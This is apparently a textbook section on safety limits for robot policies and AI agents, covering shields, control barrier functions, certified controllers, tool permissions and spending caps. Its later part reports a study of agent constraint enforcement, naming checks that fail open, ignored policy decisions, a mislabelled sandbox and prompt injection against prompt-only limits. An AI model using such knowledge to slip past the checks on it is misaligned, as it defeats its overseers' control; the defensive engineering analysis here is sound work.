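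### Shields around learned policies

A *shield* checks each action that a learned policy proposes and blocks any that would break a rule, such as "never open the gripper while it is above the cup". In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), engineers write the rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements with words like "never" and "until". In the paper's experiments, shielded policies performed at least as well as unshielded ones.

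A shield needs at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which situations. The paper argues that this is unavoidable when the allowed actions depend on the surroundings. The model is much smaller than a full description of the skill, but it can still be wrong.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) builds on a method that derives the check from a proof. Engineers first prove that a controller model that leaves many choices open is safe. Software then turns the model into a monitor that accepts exactly the actions the model allows in the current state. The policy can choose any action the monitor accepts.

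### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function lets software change a command only as much as safety requires, instead of replacing the controller. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, start from a function h of the robot's state that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. For the 0.5 m rule,

h = d − 0.5.

Every command then has to satisfy the barrier inequality

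dh/dt ≥ −κh,

where κ is a rate constant. The inequality limits how fast the robot may use up its remaining margin, and at the edge the margin may not shrink at all. (Ames and colleagues also allow other increasing functions of h in place of κh.)

Let κ be 1 per second, and suppose the person stands still. If the hand approaches at speed v, then dh/dt = −v, and the inequality becomes v ≤ d − 0.5. At 1.0 m, the approach speed may not exceed 0.5 m/s. Suppose a VLA commands 0.8 m/s straight toward the person. The filter finds the closest permitted command by solving

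minimize ‖u − u_VLA‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −κh,

which lowers the speed to 0.5 m/s. If the hand keeps approaching at the highest permitted speed, the margin is 0.5e^(−t) meters after t seconds. It falls to about 2.5 cm after three seconds but never reaches zero.

The limit is stricter if the person is also moving toward the robot:

| Distance | Highest approach speed, person standing still | Person approaching at 0.3 m/s |
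|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.2 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.2 m/s | The hand must retreat at 0.1 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | The hand must retreat at 0.3 m/s |

Ames and colleagues state as their main theorem that, under some smoothness conditions, a robot that starts in the safe region and always obeys the inequality stays there. If a disturbance pushes it out, obeying the same inequality brings it back. At 0.4 m from a person standing still, for example, the hand has to retreat at 0.1 m/s or faster.

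The theorem assumes that the robot can carry out the filtered command. With κ = 2, the filter would permit 2 m/s at a distance of 1.5 m. An arm that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 2 m to stop from that speed but has only 1 m before it reaches the 0.5 m limit, so engineers have to choose a κ that suits the arm's braking. The theorem also assumes correct measurements. If the camera places the person 0.2 m too far away, the hand can come within 0.3 m while the filter calculates 0.5 m. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed robot stays within a somewhat enlarged version of the safe region. A cautious engineer would therefore set the minimum distance above 0.5 m.

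### A controller computed from the step's specification

A filter corrects the commands of a controller designed without the safety rule in mind. In *CSymPlan*, Narendra, Saini and colleagues (2026) instead compute a controller from a statement of where the robot must go and what it must avoid. They call the method symbolic, and its symbols are cells in a grid of positions and velocities rather than facts such as holding(A).

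For pick-up(A), the method could produce the motion that brings the hand next to A while keeping it away from a cup:

1. Engineers reduce the seven-joint arm to the position and velocity of its hand. The controller chooses an acceleration for the hand, and a formula converts it into joint torques.
2. They record test motions to find out how far the real arm and its measurements deviate from this simple model, and set a bound on each kind of error.
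3. Software divides the possible positions and velocities into cells. For each cell and acceleration, it computes every cell the hand might be in one time step later, given the error bounds.
4. It marks the goal cells as winning and works backward. A safe cell is winning if some acceleration leads only to winning cells:

   Wᵢ = Goal ∪ { s ∈ Safe : Next(s, u) ⊆ Wᵢ₊₁ for some u }.

5. It stores a suitable acceleration for each winning cell. During execution, the robot looks up its current cell 1,000 times per second.

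The fourth step requires a strong plan, in the sense introduced earlier, because the acceleration must work for every outcome within the bounds.

In a simulated scene, building the table took 290 seconds, and the table is valid for only one goal and one arrangement of obstacles. Narendra and colleagues therefore made a second version that recomputes the winning cells while the robot works, using an obstacle map that a depth camera updates ten times per second. On a Franka FR3 arm, this version reached the goal in 27 of 30 trials. In the other three, the robot stopped because the software had no valid certified command. The researchers observed no safety violations, but with only 30 trials, the true rate could be as high as about 10%.

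They also compared the method with others on simulated shelves, mazes and moving obstacles:

| Method | Reached the goal | Broke a safety limit | Stopped or timed out | Mean computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSymPlan | 94% | 0% | 6% | 155 ms |
| Barrier function filter | 83% | 1.3% | 15.7% | 3.1 ms |
| Path planner with a separate tracking controller | 74% | 9.3% | 16.7% | 210 ms |

The barrier filter was fifty times faster than CSymPlan, but it uses only the current margin, so it can steer the robot into a dead end. The path planner, which is the most similar to the geometric checks described earlier, had the most violations, partly because the arm doesn't follow a planned path exactly.

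#### What the certificate assumes

Narendra and colleagues prove that the arm reaches its goal safely if five assumptions hold. The computed next cells must cover every move the modeled hand could make, and the safe and goal cells must lie entirely inside the real safe and goal regions. The difference between the commanded and actual acceleration must stay within the error bound. The obstacle map must match the room, and the safety margin must be large enough for the hand and any tool it holds. The first two assumptions concern the computation, and engineers can check them beforehand. The other three depend on the robot and the room, so the hardware trials support but don't prove them.

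The map can be out of date when people are nearby. In the trials with a moving obstacle, the map was 70 ms old on average when the software requested a new computation, which took another 135 ms. A person's hand moving at 1 m/s covers about 20 cm in the combined 205 ms.

The certificate also covers only the position of the robot's hand, so the elbow could still hit the cup. The hand's orientation isn't part of the model, so the certificate can't ensure the side grasp that block A needs for the low shelf. It also can't ensure that the fingers hold A firmly.

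### Limits on software tools

An agent's software tools can have similar limits, even though software has no braking distance. The table gives examples for the agent that pays suppliers.

| Limit | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The agent's bank login can pay suppliers on a fixed list but can't add new ones | It pays the wrong supplier on the list |
| Sandbox, an isolated environment for running code | The tool can read and write only the invoice folder | It deletes an invoice |
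| Spending cap | The bank refuses to pay out more than 500 dollars a day | It makes two wrong payments of 200 dollars |
| Network rule | The tool can connect only to the bank | It puts private data in the payment reference |

Unlike MCP's hints, these limits don't depend on the tool's developer being honest, as long as someone else enforces them. Their effect also depends on where they apply. For example, a network rule on the company's computers can't stop a tool on an outside server from passing on the supplier's bank details.

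Software that enforces a spending cap should also check and reserve the money in a single operation. Suppose the agent has spent 300 dollars today and starts ten payments of 200 dollars at the same moment. If the software checks every payment against the 300 dollars before recording any of them, all ten pass and the total reaches 2,300 dollars. The software should count a timed-out payment as spent until somebody finds out whether it went through.

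### Requested, checked or impossible

Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, measured how agent software enforces its constraints. They studied 496 places in 40 popular open-source systems where a program calls a language model and acts on the reply. AI agents extracted 5,017 constraints from the code, and people reviewed a sample. The study distinguishes three levels of assurance, illustrated here with the daily cap:

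| Level | A cap of 500 dollars a day | Share of constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | The prompt tells the model not to spend more | 21.9% |
| Code-checked | The program adds up the payments and refuses any that would exceed the cap | 70.5% |
| Capability-bound | The agent can use only a prepaid account, which somebody tops up to 500 dollars each morning | 7.6% |

A prompt-only constraint fails if the model makes a mistake or follows instructions an attacker planted in its input. A code-checked constraint fails if the check has a bug. According to Weng and colleagues, a capability-bound constraint doesn't fail at all, but this is true only if the capability is really absent. Removing send_payment achieves little if the agent can still run arbitrary code on a computer that stores the bank password.

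The overall shares would give an auditor too favorable a picture, because many of the constraints concern only message format. Among constraints on meaning, 28% were prompt-only, 61% code-checked and 10% capability-bound. The capability-bound share was slightly lower for calls whose replies could steer the program or run as code than for other calls (6.7% compared with 9.8%).

To find missing constraints, a separate AI agent read a description of each call's purpose, but not the code, and worked out which constraints the call needed. Of the constraints that required a capability boundary, only 25% had one, while 40% had just a code check and 8% had just an instruction in the prompt. Code checks were present both before and after the call at 82% of the call sites, but only 5.3% of the sites met all the constraints they needed. An auditor who only confirms that checks exist would miss most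 of these gaps.

Some of the checks did not work when they were needed. Gemini CLI, a coding agent, has an optional safety feature that uses a model to check whether a proposed tool call follows the security policy. If the model's reply is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the code allows the call, which engineers call *failing open*. In Skyvern, which operates web browsers, the policy software refused a forbidden click in every test, but the code that performs clicks never read the decision. Codewhale's documentation calls one feature "sandboxed", but the program runs the model's Python code without a sandbox.

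Weng and colleagues examined 60 exploitable weaknesses and triggered 38 of them. Small changes to the code stopped the original exploit in all 38 cases but fully closed only 23 of the weaknesses. Some of the others needed a judgment about meaning that a simple rule can't make.

### Variables the limit doesn't include

A limit covers only the quantities that its software measures. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) shows this with barrier filters. A filter that protects only the hand lets the forearm swing into a glass. Extending protection to the wrist and forearm, but not the elbow or upper arm, reduced the share of simulated runs in which the robot disturbed a stationary object from 31.3% to 25.2%.

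On a physical arm, the full system reduced the runs in which the arm touched the hazard from 11 of 16 to 3 of 16. Agarwal lists several reasons why the theorem's guarantee doesn't carry over to the real system, including estimated shapes and movement between camera updates. In 6 of 624 simulated runs, a model misnamed the hazard and the filter protected a different object. When the filter finds no command that satisfies all its constraints, the robot executes the VLA's original command.

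Some limits are hard to express as a distance. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a robot must move a bag without spilling its contents, and the filter learns from camera images which situations are dangerous. Without a filter, the robot always spilled the contents. A similar filter might protect the cup of water that the symbolic vocabulary had no word for. But the barrier inequality would only keep a learned score above zero, so the water could still spill if the score was wrong.

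### Limits that prevent the step from working

A safe robot may fail to do its job. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, placed an obstacle in the direct path of a Franka arm and ran two VLAs with and without a barrier filter. Without the filter, the arm hit the obstacle in every run. With it, the arm never did. The table shows how often the robot completed the task, in 20 runs per entry:

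| Version | π0.5, sponge into basket | π0.5, close drawer | GR00T N1.5, sponge into basket | GR00T N1.5, close drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 30% | 45% | 35% | 70% |
| Filter | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Filter, more varied training demonstrations | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Filter, training demonstrations around obstacles | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

The filter pushed the arm into positions that were rare in the VLA's training data, and π0.5 in particular seldom recovered. Training on the same number of demonstrations with more varied paths largely solved this problem. The filter was still needed, because without it π0.5 avoided the obstacle in only 80% of runs on the sponge task, even after the varied training.

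A success rate measured without the filter can therefore be badly wrong once the filter is on. Engineers should test the skill and the filter together. The filter should also notify the executive when it changes a command, so that the executive doesn't keep retrying a motion that the filter will stop.

Sometimes the limit rules out the step. A robot that has to stay 0.5 m from people can't place a block in someone's hand, but a planner that doesn't know about the rule will still treat plans that include a handover as valid. The limit should then appear in the step's precondition. Similarly, the spending cap blocks the third payment in a plan with three payments of 200 dollars. If the company has already canceled an old contract on the assumption that all three payments would go through, it avoids overspending but is left with neither the old contract nor the completed payments.

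### Permitted actions that are still wrong

An action can stay within the limits and still be wrong for the plan step. A robot can keep its distance from everyone but pick up block B instead of block A, and an agent can stay below its spending cap but pay 200 dollars to the wrong supplier on the approved list. Only a check against the plan step itself would catch these errors.

A company can narrow the limits to a closed payment mandate, which covers a single payment. The agent then has almost no room to choose a wrong payment, but somebody has to create a new permission for every step. If the manager fails to notice that the invoice is forged, the bank will still pay it.
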